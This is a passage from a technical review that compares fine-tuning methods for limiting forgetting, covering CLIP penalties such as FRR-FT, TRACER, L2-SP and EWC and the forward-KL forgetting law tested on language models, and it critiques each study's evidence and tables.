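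The gains are more modest in the last column, which covers renditions, adversarial photographs and sketches. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy there by between six and nine points, and FRR-FT recovered nearly all of that, finishing within a point of the reference model each time. FRR-FT's improvement over the reference model comes mostly from V2, where ordinary fine-tuning helps too. On ImageNet-R, FRR-FT was worse than the reference model for every backbone, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, while on sketches it was better by 3.0 to 4.5. These are all changes in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the FRR-FT model and the reference model gave different answers, so the results don't show how far FRR-FT kept the outputs the same.

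For ResNet-50, the published averages are 46.29% for FRR-FT and 43.56% for the reference model, but averaging the individual scores gives 46.79% and 43.06%. The corrected averages make FRR-FT's gain one percentage point larger. They also contradict the claim that no other method improved OOD accuracy on this backbone, since CAR-FT, which penalises changes in how CLIP recognises an image's context, averaged 43.42%.

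The L2-SP results complicate the case for FRR-FT the most. On ViT-B/16, L2-SP averaged 62.37% OOD, less than a point behind FRR-FT, and beat the reference model on all four shifted datasets. It also beat FRR-FT on ImageNet-R (78.73% against 75.54%) and ImageNet-A (52.12% against 50.16%). A plain weight penalty can therefore preserve OOD accuracy very well, but here it held ImageNet accuracy to 75.52%, a gain little more than half that of plain fine-tuning. On ViT-B/32, L2-SP scored higher on ImageNet than plain fine-tuning, with an OOD average of 47.46%. On ResNet-50 it reached only 64.42% on ImageNet, so that model had hardly learned the task.

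This looks like one penalty at three very different effective strengths. L2-SP's results vary so much with the strength of the penalty that a single point for each backbone is weak evidence of the best trade-off. A fairer test would vary λ for every method and compare OOD accuracy at equal ImageNet accuracy. FRR-FT might still win that test, because its 83.28% ImageNet accuracy is well above what L2-SP reached in these runs while keeping its OOD gains.

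### Where the reference model knows little

The reference model misclassifies most wildlife photographs and satellite images, so preserving its answers on them is not an obvious goal. FRR-FT still had the highest OOD accuracy of any method on iWildCam for all four backbones. With ViT-B/16 it reached 78.29%, 14 points more than plain fine-tuning.

Preservation can hardly explain that gain, because the reference model misidentifies 85% of the animals. With this backbone, every other penalty also raised accuracy on familiar cameras, L2-SP by 6 points and the rest by 10 or 11. The plain fine-tuning run may have been a poor one, or the penalties may have reduced overfitting. With ViT-L/14, where plain fine-tuning reached 76.34% OOD accuracy, FRR-FT added only 1.5 points and led CAR-FT by 0.02 points.

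Recall and F1 on this benchmark average over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. On ViT-L/14, FRR-FT had lower OOD recall than plain fine-tuning (42.62% against 43.69%) and lower OOD F1 (43.44% against 45.35%). Its ID recall and F1 were also lower than CAR-FT's. On ViT-B/32, LDIFS had much better ID recall than FRR-FT (49.68% against 40.99%). Higher accuracy with lower recall suggests better results on common animals and worse ones on rare species, which could be a drawback in a wildlife survey.

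On FMoW, the satellite benchmark, FRR-FT raised OOD accuracy by 1.0 to 2.3 points over plain fine-tuning. Methods that held the model back lowered it. L2-SP did so on every backbone, including by 11 points on ResNet-50, and CaRot did so by 18 points on ViT-B/16.

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned two backbones on EuroSAT's satellite images and tested them zero-shot on eleven other datasets. With ViT-B/32, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.83% before fine-tuning, 82.29% after plain fine-tuning and 89.87% after FRR-FT. On nine of the eleven datasets, FRR-FT ended within 0.06 points of the reference model. On the other two, it gained 0.28 points (CIFAR-100) and 1.95 points (RESISC45, a dataset of aerial scenes).

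Such tiny differences could mean excellent preservation, or that the model scarcely changed. The peak learning rate was 10⁻⁷, 300 times lower than on ImageNet. Plain fine-tuning still changed the model noticeably, so the learning rate alone can't explain the result, but a strong penalty would keep the model from changing much at any learning rate. The gain on aerial scenes suggests that FRR-FT learned something about views from above. How much it learned is unknown because the results do not include accuracy on EuroSAT itself, so the comparison with plain fine-tuning does not control for task performance.

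### The perturbation experiment

The claim that other distances are "imperfect" proxies for function distance rests partly on an experiment without fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues moved CLIP in ten random directions in each of parameter, feature, logit and function space, matching the size of the moves across spaces. They then measured loss and accuracy on ImageNet and its four variants. Moves in parameter, feature and logit space severely damaged performance, while moves in function space barely changed it, even at the largest size tested.

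A shift of the same numerical size can have very different effects in different spaces. CLIP multiplies its cosines by about 100 to get logits, so a shift of 0.1 in the gap between two cosines changes the odds between the two classes by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A shift of 0.1 in the gap between the two logits changes the odds by a factor of only 1.1. The effects differ because the two gaps are the same quantity in different units. It would not be surprising if converting the logits to another scale flattened the curve for function space.

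Yuan and colleagues recognised the problem for parameters, where they used much smaller moves (0.0004, against 0.1 to 1.0 in the other spaces) to get comparable changes in performance. They did not make a similar adjustment among features, logits and functions. In a further comparison they used 0.0004 in every space, which does not correct for the problem at all.

The perturbation sizes are hard to interpret. One caption gives them as 2% of the norm of the model's weights, but elsewhere they are absolute numbers, and the discussion of the 0.0004 results describes a collapse at 0.005. If "feature space" meant CLIP's final image vectors, scaled to length 1, a collapse at that size would be impossible. Moving such a vector by 0.005 changes the gap between two cosines by at most about 0.01, and so the odds between two classes by at most a factor of e, or 2.7. For a random direction in 512 dimensions,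 the odds would typically change by less than 5%, which could alter only a few close classifications. The perturbation must have acted on something else, perhaps on the weights along directions derived from the features, in which case the size of the feature change is unknown.

Function distance also has an advantage by definition, because accuracy barely changes when outputs barely change, at least on inputs like those used to measure the distance. Any model would then have a flat curve, so the curve would not be evidence that training with a function penalty preserves accuracy on sketches.

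A fairer version would adjust each kind of move until it did the same damage on ordinary ImageNet images, then compare the damage on sketches and renditions. Even then, random directions may be a poor guide to the directions that training takes. In Chopra and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights by 38% of their original norm and raised ImageNet accuracy by more than 11 points, whereas a random move of that size would almost certainly have wrecked the model.

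### Which penalty does the work

FRR-FT has two penalties, and only one of them measures distance from the reference model. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained with each alone, but their account of the results conflicts with their own table. In the main text, they write that alignment alone restores the reference model's OOD accuracy. For ViT-B/32, they add, consistency alone raises it only to 48.5%, short of the reference model's 49.8%. The appendix table has these results the other way round:

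| Penalty, as labelled in the appendix | ViT-B/32: ImageNet (%) | ViT-B/32: OOD (%) | ViT-B/16: ImageNet (%) | ViT-B/16: OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.17 | 45.39 | 81.27 | 54.60 |
| Alignment | 78.55 | 48.50 | 83.10 | 58.77 |
| Consistency | 78.06 | 51.67 | 82.65 | 62.66 |
| Both | 78.98 | 52.17 | 83.28 | 63.04 |
| Reference model | 63.34 | 49.79 | 68.33 | 59.44 |

If the text is right and the table's labels are swapped, the case for function distance is strong. Alignment alone would reach 51.67% and 62.66%, better than every competing method in the comparison, and consistency would add at most half a percentage point.

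If the table is right, nearly all of FRR-FT's OOD accuracy comes from its consistency penalty, which doesn't use the reference model. Alignment alone would still help, recovering about 70% of the loss on ViT-B/32 and 85% on ViT-B/16. But LDIFS, a feature penalty on unaltered images, did better on both backbones, with OOD accuracies of 50.09% and 60.43%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower. Adding alignment to consistency would gain only 0.50 and 0.38 points. Yuan and colleagues don't report variation across repeated runs. In similar experiments by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, average OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across random seeds, so these gains are not much larger than noise.

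The other numbers don't settle which reading is correct. On both vision transformers and ResNet-50, the row labelled "consistency" has lower ImageNet accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than the row labelled "alignment" (for ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy is 71.73% against 78.16%). We would expect a pull towards the reference model to have this effect, which favours the text. On FMoW, however, training ResNet-50 with the penalty labelled "consistency" lowered OOD accuracy from 52.35% to 38.47%, while using both penalties raised it to 54.66%. This result fits the table better, because a model can satisfy a consistency penalty by making all its outputs alike, and alignment would discourage that. But aligning with a reference model that is right only 16% of the time could also lower accuracy.

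Under either reading, FRR-FT's lead could come from the altered images, which the penalties on weights, features and logits never used.

The missing control would give LDIFS and Lipsum-FT the same RandAugment copies, at the same strength, with each penalty tuned equally well. If they then caught up with FRR-FT, the altered images would explain its advantage; if not, Yuan and colleagues would have real evidence for matching outputs. Running the alignment penalty on unaltered images would test the same thing. A further run should train on the copies with their ordinary labels and no penalty, because simple augmentation might achieve much the same as the consistency penalty, which passes what the model has learned from the labels on to the copies.

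### TRACER and a reference that moves

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues took a different route to better outputs on unfamiliar images. TRACER keeps CLIP's original contrastive loss as the task loss and adds a distillation loss, which pulls the model towards a teacher. The teacher is a weighted average of every state of the model since training began:

ψ_t = (1 − ω_t) · ψ_{t−1} + ω_t · θ_t, with ω_t = κ(τ_t) / Σ_{j≤t} κ(τ_j)

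Here τ_t = (t + 0.5)/(T + 1) is the fraction of training completed by step t of T. The weight κ(τ) is proportional to 1/√(τ(1 − τ)), so it is largest at the start and end of training.

At the end of the run, the first tenth of training makes up about 20% of the teacher, and the last tenth another 20%. Halfway through the run, that first tenth makes up about 41%. In an exponential average with α = 0.99, the starting model's share falls below 0.005% after 1,000 steps. CaRot uses an exponential average as its teacher but updates it only occasionally. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues found that when the teacher was updated at every step, it quickly converged on the model being trained, leaving almost no penalty.

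TRACER's teacher is still not the reference model. ImageNet training with batches of 512 takes about 25,000 steps, and by the end the reference weights make up only about 0.3% of the teacher's weight average. The pull comes from the whole early part of the run, when the model had learned some of the task but had not yet moved far from the reference.

The distillation loss combines four comparisons between the model and its teacher. The first matches their image and text vectors directly, the second matches the pattern of similarities within a batch, and the other two compare one model's images with the other's texts. TRACER therefore mixes feature distance with distances between outputs. The first two comparisons were the most useful on their own, and using all four worked best.

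On ViT-B/16, TRACER averaged 65.46% on the four shifted datasets and scored 82.76% on ImageNet. It beat the reference model on all four shifted datasets, including ImageNet-A (54.72% against 49.95%) and ImageNet-R (79.30% against 77.71%), where FRR-FT scored below the reference model. The TRACER paper did not test FRR-FT, and the two papers report such different scores for the same baselines that comparing their results is weak evidence of which method is better.

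| Method, on ViT-B/16 | Yuan and colleagues: ImageNet / OOD (%) | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues: ImageNet / OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.27 / 54.60 | 82.83 / 57.08 |
| L2-SP | 75.52 / 62.37 | 82.87 / 57.34 |
| CAR-FT | 82.66 / 59.26 | 83.27 / 62.98 |
| Lipsum-FT | 81.39 / 54.62 | 83.33 / 62.70 |
| CaRot | 82.76 / 58.44 | 83.16 / 64.03 |
| FRR-FT | 83.28 / 63.04 | not tested |
| TRACER | not tested | 82.76 / 65.46 |

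Lipsum-FT left OOD accuracy unchanged in one set of runs and raised it by 5.6 points in the other. Nam and colleagues, who designed it, also reported 62.7%. If a well-tuned logit penalty achieves that accuracy, FRR-FT's advantage over it shrinks from 8.4 points to 0.3, and CaRot overtakes FRR-FT. Learning rates may explain part of the disagreement, since Yuan and colleagues used a peak rate three times as high, which also did more damage in plain fine-tuning. FRR-FT might therefore do even better at the lower rate.

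The ranking also changes with the backbone. On ViT-L/14, TRACER averaged 76.71% on the four datasets, above FRR-FT's 74.25%. On ResNet-50, it averaged 42.75%, slightly below the reference model, while FRR-FT averaged 46.79%. Plain fine-tuning of ResNet-50 gave almost the same results in both papers, so this difference is harder to attribute to the training set-up. For ViT-L/14, the five scores that Yuan and colleagues give for plain fine-tuning exactly match the LP-FT scores in the other paper, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

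Asadollahzadeh and colleagues credit the moving teacher with most of TRACER's success. Self-distillation from the fixed reference model averaged 59.55%, 5.9 points less than TRACER. But for fixed distillation they cite the original 2015 method, which matches output probabilities, so the two methods probably differ in their losses as well as their teachers. FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with its contrastive loss and no teacher, averaged 60.61%, 3.5 points better than plain fine-tuning. A cleaner test would freeze the teacher and keep TRACER's task loss and all four of its comparisons.

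Changing the weighting in the average comes closer to such a test, because it leaves the losses unchanged. Shifting the most weight from the middle of training to the two ends raised average OOD accuracy over five shifted datasets, the four above plus ObjectNet, from 62.79% to 64.22%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.19% to 81.91%. Over the range tested, the choice of teacher thus trades ImageNet accuracy against OOD accuracy.

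TRACER's results include a sweep over the strength λ of the distillation loss, which is missing for FRR-FT. As λ rose from 0.1 to 10, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.25% to 80.52%. OOD accuracy over the five datasets rose from 61.86% to a peak of 64.12% at λ = 1.5, then fell to 63.27%. It stayed well above the reference model's 58.39% throughout, so TRACER's lead over the reference does not depend on one particular value of λ.

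TRACER also kept CLIP's confidence realistic. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on the five OOD datasets was 0.073, compared with 0.074 for the reference model and 0.184 for FLYP. TRACER's layers also stayed very similar to the reference model's, scoring above 0.97 on a measure of representational similarity computed on ImageNet photographs. That measure ignores rotations of the features, so the high scores do not show that the features themselves stayed the same.

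### Weight and output penalties tested by others

Authors who propose a method have reason to tune it more carefully than its rivals. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a more neutral comparison, because it proposes neither of the penalties that matter here. It introduces the ImageNet-RIB benchmark, which uses eight variants of ImageNet, including the four above, ObjectNet, and synthetic cartoons, drawings and corrupted photographs. A model trains on one variant and is tested on the other seven before and after training. Repeating this for all eight and averaging the changes in accuracy gives the model's robustness score, in percentage points.

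The two penalties are EWC, which penalises changes in important weights, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the fine-tuning images. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 models with different pre-training.

| Pre-training | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with augmentation | +1.3 | +2.8 | +3.1 |
| ImageNet-21K, with augmentation | −5.5 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
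| OpenAI's CLIP, already fine-tuned on ImageNet | −38.0 | −12.7 | −33.1 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, with its zero-shot classifier | −31.2 | −8.8 | −24.9 |

For the model pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet, the output penalty was ahead by 0.3 points, practically a tie. For CLIP, it prevented about a fifth of the damage at best, while the weight penalty prevented roughly two-thirds or more. The CLIP result contradicts the idea that matching outputs is always better than restraining weights, but it fits the linear examples in the previous section, where an output penalty on ID images left the model free to change in directions where the fine-tuning data vary little. LwF applies its output penalty only on the fine-tuning images, and some of these ImageNet variants are small. ImageNet-A, for example, has 7,500 images.

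EWC's advantage came partly from learning less. After the ImageNet-fine-tuned CLIP model was trained on sketches, its accuracy on those sketches was 73.8% with EWC and 98.0% with LwF. For the ImageNet-1K model, the figures were 50.3% and 95.1%. LwF matched EWC's robustness there while learning far more. Neither pair meets the condition of equal task performance, and the near-tie in the first row is a good result for the output penalty.

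However, LwF did less damage than EWC in two ResNet-50 CLIP models pre-trained on 12 and 15 million images, and in a ResNet-50 classifier pre-trained on ImageNet. Among the models pre-trained on ImageNet data, averaging weights usually gave the best results. For the ViT-B/16 in the first row, averaging the reference model with the results of plain fine-tuning, EWC and LwF gave +3.9, better than any single penalty.

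The optimiser matters even more than the penalty. All these runs used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. When Hwang and colleagues switched to AdamW at 10⁻⁵, a common choice for CLIP, plain fine-tuning of the zero-shot model lost 0.9 points instead of 31.2 and still fitted the fine-tuning data almost perfectly. They did not repeat EWC and LwF under those settings, where either penalty would have had little loss to prevent. EWC's large lead on CLIP therefore comes from settings where plain fine-tuning is unusually destructive.

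## Which distance best predicts what a fine-tuned model forgets

Most of the CLIP experiments above tested distances as penalties, not as predictors of forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed an "empirical forgetting law" that predicts how much a model forgets from the forward KL between the reference model and the fine-tuned model, averaged over inputs from the new task. The law requires no data from the old tasks, which is useful because a large language model has too many old tasks to list.

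Shenfeld and colleagues arrived at the rule by comparing two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The RL models had forgotten less than the SFT models at the same accuracy on a new task, and the researchers looked for a quantity that would explain the difference.

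### A small network that learns parity and forgets clothes

RL on language models is slow, so the search for a predictor of forgetting used a three-layer network and two tasks. The old task is to classify pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and the new one is to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. The network outputs a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many output distributions therefore solve the task perfectly, much as a language model can answer a question correctly in many wordings.

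Shenfeld and colleagues pre-trained the network on 500 images from each task, drawing each parity label at random from the five correct digits. They then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured forgetting on the clothing task. One SFT version used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits, and 1 and 5 for odd ones. The RL version rewarded any digit of the right parity. They varied the learning rate, schedule and length of training, and included checkpoints from partway through, which gave about 500 models per method.

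Forgetting was fitted as a quadratic function of each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the fitted curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
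| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

(L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, and L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector of length 1.)

Forward KL predicted forgetting best, and the SFT and RL models fell on a single curve. But the L2 distance between outputs did no better than two of the three weight measures, and about as well as the activation measures, so the table does not show that comparing outputs is always better than comparing weights. The choice of divergence mattered as much as the choice between outputs, weights and activations. FRR-FT, the functional alignment method tested on CLIP, penalises squared output differences, so the success of forward KL is not direct evidence for that method.

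One likely reason for the gap between divergences is that some of them level off. Suppose the reference model gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2 for some image. One fine-tuned model gives "0" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.9999. Each splits the remainder evenly among the other four even digits.

| Measure | Model at 0.99 | Model at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.883 | 0.894 |
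| Total variation | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| Reverse KL | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Forward KL | 3.19 | 6.87 |

If the second model has trained for longer and forgotten more, forward KL differs clearly between the two models, but the L2 distance is nearly the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because reverse KL also levels off in the example and still reached an R² of 0.93.

It is also odd that the Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting much less well than a KL divergence measured on digits. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task's inputs, so for small parameter changes the distance should approximate the change in outputs that matters for forgetting. Perhaps many of the changes were too large for the approximation to hold.

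The set-up may favour output distances. Both tasks share the same ten outputs, and an extra input indicates the task. A network that learns to answer "0" or "1" for every digit could easily start doing the same for clothes, and KL on the digits would detect this behaviour. Giving each task its own outputs would test whether the rule depends on this overlap.

The analysis also pools models that have learned parity to different degrees, which tends to raise R². This applies to all the measures, though, so it does not explain why forward KL had the highest R².

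### Choosing labels that keep KL low

These are correlations, but Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened by constructing "oracle" labels that solve the parity task while staying as close as possible to the reference model.

Let p be the reference model's probabilities for an image, S the set of correct digits, and q any distribution that gives all its probability to S. Then

KL(q, p) = KL(q, p(· | S)) − log p(S)

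The last term does not depend on q, so the closest distribution is p(· | S): the reference model's own probabilities for the correct digits, scaled up to sum to one. (Shenfeld and colleagues define the oracle with forward KL, which is infinite for any q that rules out digits p allows. Letting the probability of a wrong digit shrink towards zero leads to the same answer.)

For example, suppose the reference model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.18 and the wrong digits 0.10 in total. The oracle raises each correct digit's probability to 0.20, so the reverse KL is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Labelling every even digit 0 is also perfectly accurate, but its reverse KL is log(1/0.18) ≈ 1.71, about 16 times as large.

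SFT on oracle labels had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than any other method, including RL. SFT on arbitrary labels had done worse than RL, so the labels must matter more than the training algorithm. A further experiment supports this conclusion, since a network trained by SFT on an RL model's outputs matched that model on both tasks.

However, the intervention does not show that KL predicts forgetting better than other distances do. Labels that resemble what the network already outputs produce small gradients, so the weights, the activations and the L2 distance between outputs probably changed less too. Training on two sets of labels with equal forward KL but different L2 distances, for instance, would help show which of those two distances matters.

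### Language models and the advantage of RL

The same algebra may explain why RL causes less forgetting. A model that samples its own answers and keeps only the correct ones learns from p(· | S), the closest fully correct distribution to its current one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this kind of training converges to the fully correct model with the lowest reverse KL from the starting point. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, and the theorem concerns reverse KL, whereas the forgetting law uses forward KL.

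Their experiments on science questions support the same conclusion. They compared four methods, including GRPO, a form of RL that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A simpler method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that learned from fixed examples of right and wrong answers behaved more like SFT. Learning from the model's own answers helped, whether or not training also used the wrong ones.

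To test the law in language models, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. Forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining variation to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and note that the errors average zero. This is not evidence of noise, because the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero. They give R² values for the rival measures only in the small network, so it is unclear whether KL also predicts forgetting better than weight or feature distance in language models.

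One feature measure did distinguish RL from SFT. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a score for how well the model's features kept their nearest neighbours was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, though the models had similar accuracy on the new task.

### Why inputs from the new task might be enough

If KL were measured on the old task's inputs, its link with forgetting would be almost a matter of definition. Suppose the reference model has learned the old task so well that the correct answers follow its probabilities p. If fine-tuning changes these to q, the average loss rises by

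E_{y∼p} [−log q(y) + log p(y)] = KL(p, q)

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives the result that forgetting equals forward KL when both are averaged over the old task's inputs. This applies to forgetting measured by loss, not accuracy, but it is a reason to prefer forward KL over reverse KL.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on images of digits and forgetting on images of clothes. The definition of KL doesn't connect the two measurements, since two models can agree on every fine-tuning image and disagree elsewhere, as in the earlier example of lemons and limes. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain the connection.

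Part of an explanation comes from looking at gradients near the reference weights. Let δ = θ − θ₀, and let J(x) contain the derivatives of the outputs for x with respect to the weights. For a small δ, the output for x changes by J(x)δ, so half the average squared change over any set of inputs is

½ δᵀMδ, with M = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]

The gradient of this penalty is Mδ. A small gradient step of size η moves the weights by −ηMδ, which changes their squared distance from the reference by about

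−2η · δᵀMδ

Since δᵀMδ is an average of squares, this can't be positive. An output penalty on digits, or any other inputs, therefore never pushes the weights further from the reference weights, and it pulls them closer unless the outputs on those inputs are unchanged. A KL penalty has the same property, with the Fisher matrix in place of M.

A theorem about subliminal learning uses the same algebra. In subliminal learning, one model acquires a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case in which a "teacher" model prompted to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes expresses a fondness for cats.

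The theorem, from Cloud and colleagues (2025), assumes the teacher and student start from the same weights. If the teacher has moved by a small amount Δ, the student's first step towards matching the teacher's outputs is ηMΔ. Its dot product with Δ is ηΔᵀMΔ, which again can't be negative, whatever inputs the student trains on. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for the student's outputs. An output penalty has the same setup, with the reference model as the teacher and the fine-tuned model as the student.

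*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers the first step near the shared starting weights, and that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far away. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence from handwritten digits that the alignment can last through many steps.

Even where the guarantee holds, moving the weights closer to the reference can move the model's OOD behaviour further from it. In the earlier linear model, only the first input varies in the fine-tuning data, while the OOD inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the weights have moved by (0.5, −0.4) from the reference, the squared OOD distance is 0.09. A penalty computed on the fine-tuning inputs moves the first weight back towards its reference value and leaves the second unchanged. When the displacement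 reaches (0, −0.4), the weights are closer to the reference, but the squared OOD distance has risen to 0.16.

The argument also explains penalties better than it explains prediction. If KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting only because it tracked weight distance, weight distance should predict forgetting at least as well, but in the small network it did much worse.

Prediction may depend more on the direction in which the weights move. Suppose two training runs move the weights in the same direction, but one goes twice as far. For small moves, KL roughly quadruples on both digits and clothes, so KL on digits ranks the two runs correctly. A run in another direction can have a different ratio of KL on digits to KL on clothes. Shenfeld and colleagues found some support for a shared direction, as training steps that changed KL more on digits also tended to point more towards higher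 loss on clothes. If direction matters in this way, the rule should work best among models that start from the same reference and train in similar ways on the same task.

### Tests in other language models

Some researchers already rely on the law. *GFT* (2026) uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law in its theory. Independent tests have given mixed results.

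*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, SFT gained 25.5 points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 on other tasks, while GRPO, an RL method, gained 60.4 and lost nothing. For two smaller models, the paper also reports forward KL on the new task, measured using 100 examples each. The table gives KL first, then the average drop on other tasks in points. The new tasks are following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown.

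| New task and model | SFT on the model's own answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Llama 1B | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| IFEval, Qwen 1.5B | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| MMLU, Llama 1B | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen 1.5B | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Countdown, Llama 1B | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
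| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52 across all 18 models, but it is higher within each task, at 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Pooling the tasks lowers the correlation because KL is much larger on Countdown. For example, the Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO has a higher KL than any model trained on the other two tasks, yet it forgot nothing.

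Much of the strength of the correlation between KL and forgetting comes from the difference between GRPO and SFT. GRPO always has the lowest KL and the least forgetting, so any measure that distinguishes GRPO from SFT would correlate well with forgetting. Without the GRPO models, the Countdown correlation falls from 0.90 to −0.18. In four of the six rows, the SFT model with the higher KL forgot less than the other SFT model. The samples are small, but they suggest that KL separates the two kinds of training more reliably than it ranks models within one kind.

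*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the law on models that learned new facts from documents. One dataset contained invented news that contradicted what the models had already learned, and the other contained biomedical texts. The paper correlated per-token KL on the training data with forgetting in instruction-following and mathematics.

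| Model | Training data | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six models, so a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. None of the eight correlations differs significantly from zero, so they are only weak evidence for or against the law, whatever their sign.

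How KL is averaged also affects how well it predicts forgetting. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) trained 27 versions of a Qwen model to match a frozen copy of itself that received extra help, such as a worked solution. They measured reverse KL on the new tasks and the change in accuracy on five older benchmarks. Higher KL went with more forgetting, with a rank correlation between KL and accuracy change of −0.19 for KL per token and −0.48 for KL per response.

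Average KL per token and average KL per response ranked the models quite differently, because average response length ranged from 5 to 622 tokens. One model had a KL of 4.10 per token and 20.6 per response, while another had 0.09 per token and 40.4 per response. Average accuracy on the old benchmarks never changed by more than 3 points, so there was little forgetting to predict. Each model also came from a single training run.

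Evolution strategies train a model without gradients. At each step, they try many randomly altered copies of the model and move the weights towards the alterations that scored best. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a small Qwen model on Countdown with an evolution strategy and with GRPO, and measured forgetting on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to a passage. HellaSwag accuracy fell as KL rose under the evolution strategy, but showed no association with KL under GRPO.

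GRPO caused almost no forgetting, so a correlation would be hard to detect within its runs, and its small KL penalty may have limited how far the model moved. Still, accuracy stayed stable under GRPO over a wider range of KL than the evolution strategy covered. This suggests that similar KL values went with different amounts of forgetting, contrary to the law. Weight distance separated the two methods much more clearly, since after 500 steps the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. Random changes may move the weights in many directions that barely affect Countdown but do affect other tasks, though this is a guess based on one model and one pair of tasks.

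### The same KL can cost different models different amounts

How much a model forgets at a given KL also depends on the reference model. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained language models to respond safely and then fine-tuned them on other data. Safety scores fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew, in line with the law, but at similar KL, larger models kept more of their safety score than smaller ones.

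They then changed the safety training itself. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model whose reward stays high throughout a surrounding region of limited KL. For a small reverse KL of ρ, the lowest average reward in that region is about

E[r] − √(2ρ · Var(r))

where the mean and variance are over the starting model's own responses. If two models have the same average reward but standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10, a KL of 0.02 can cost the first about 0.01 and the second about 0.02. FRPO therefore favours models with few low-reward responses. The formula assumes that KL and reward are measured on the same prompts, so it does not explain why KL on a new task predicts forgetting on an old one.

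Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained Mistral models in 48 ways, varying the data, the learning rate and the use of LoRA. Most runs ended with a per-token KL between 0.02 and 0.3. In this range, FRPO models kept more of their safety score than GRPO models at similar KL. Above about 0.3, the models stopped being helpful, so including those runs could make a correlation look strong only because it compared working models with broken ones.

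This is consistent with a law that applies to one reference model at a time, as in the small parity network, but it means that the same KL value can correspond to different amounts of forgetting for different reference models.

### Features and weights as predictors in CLIP

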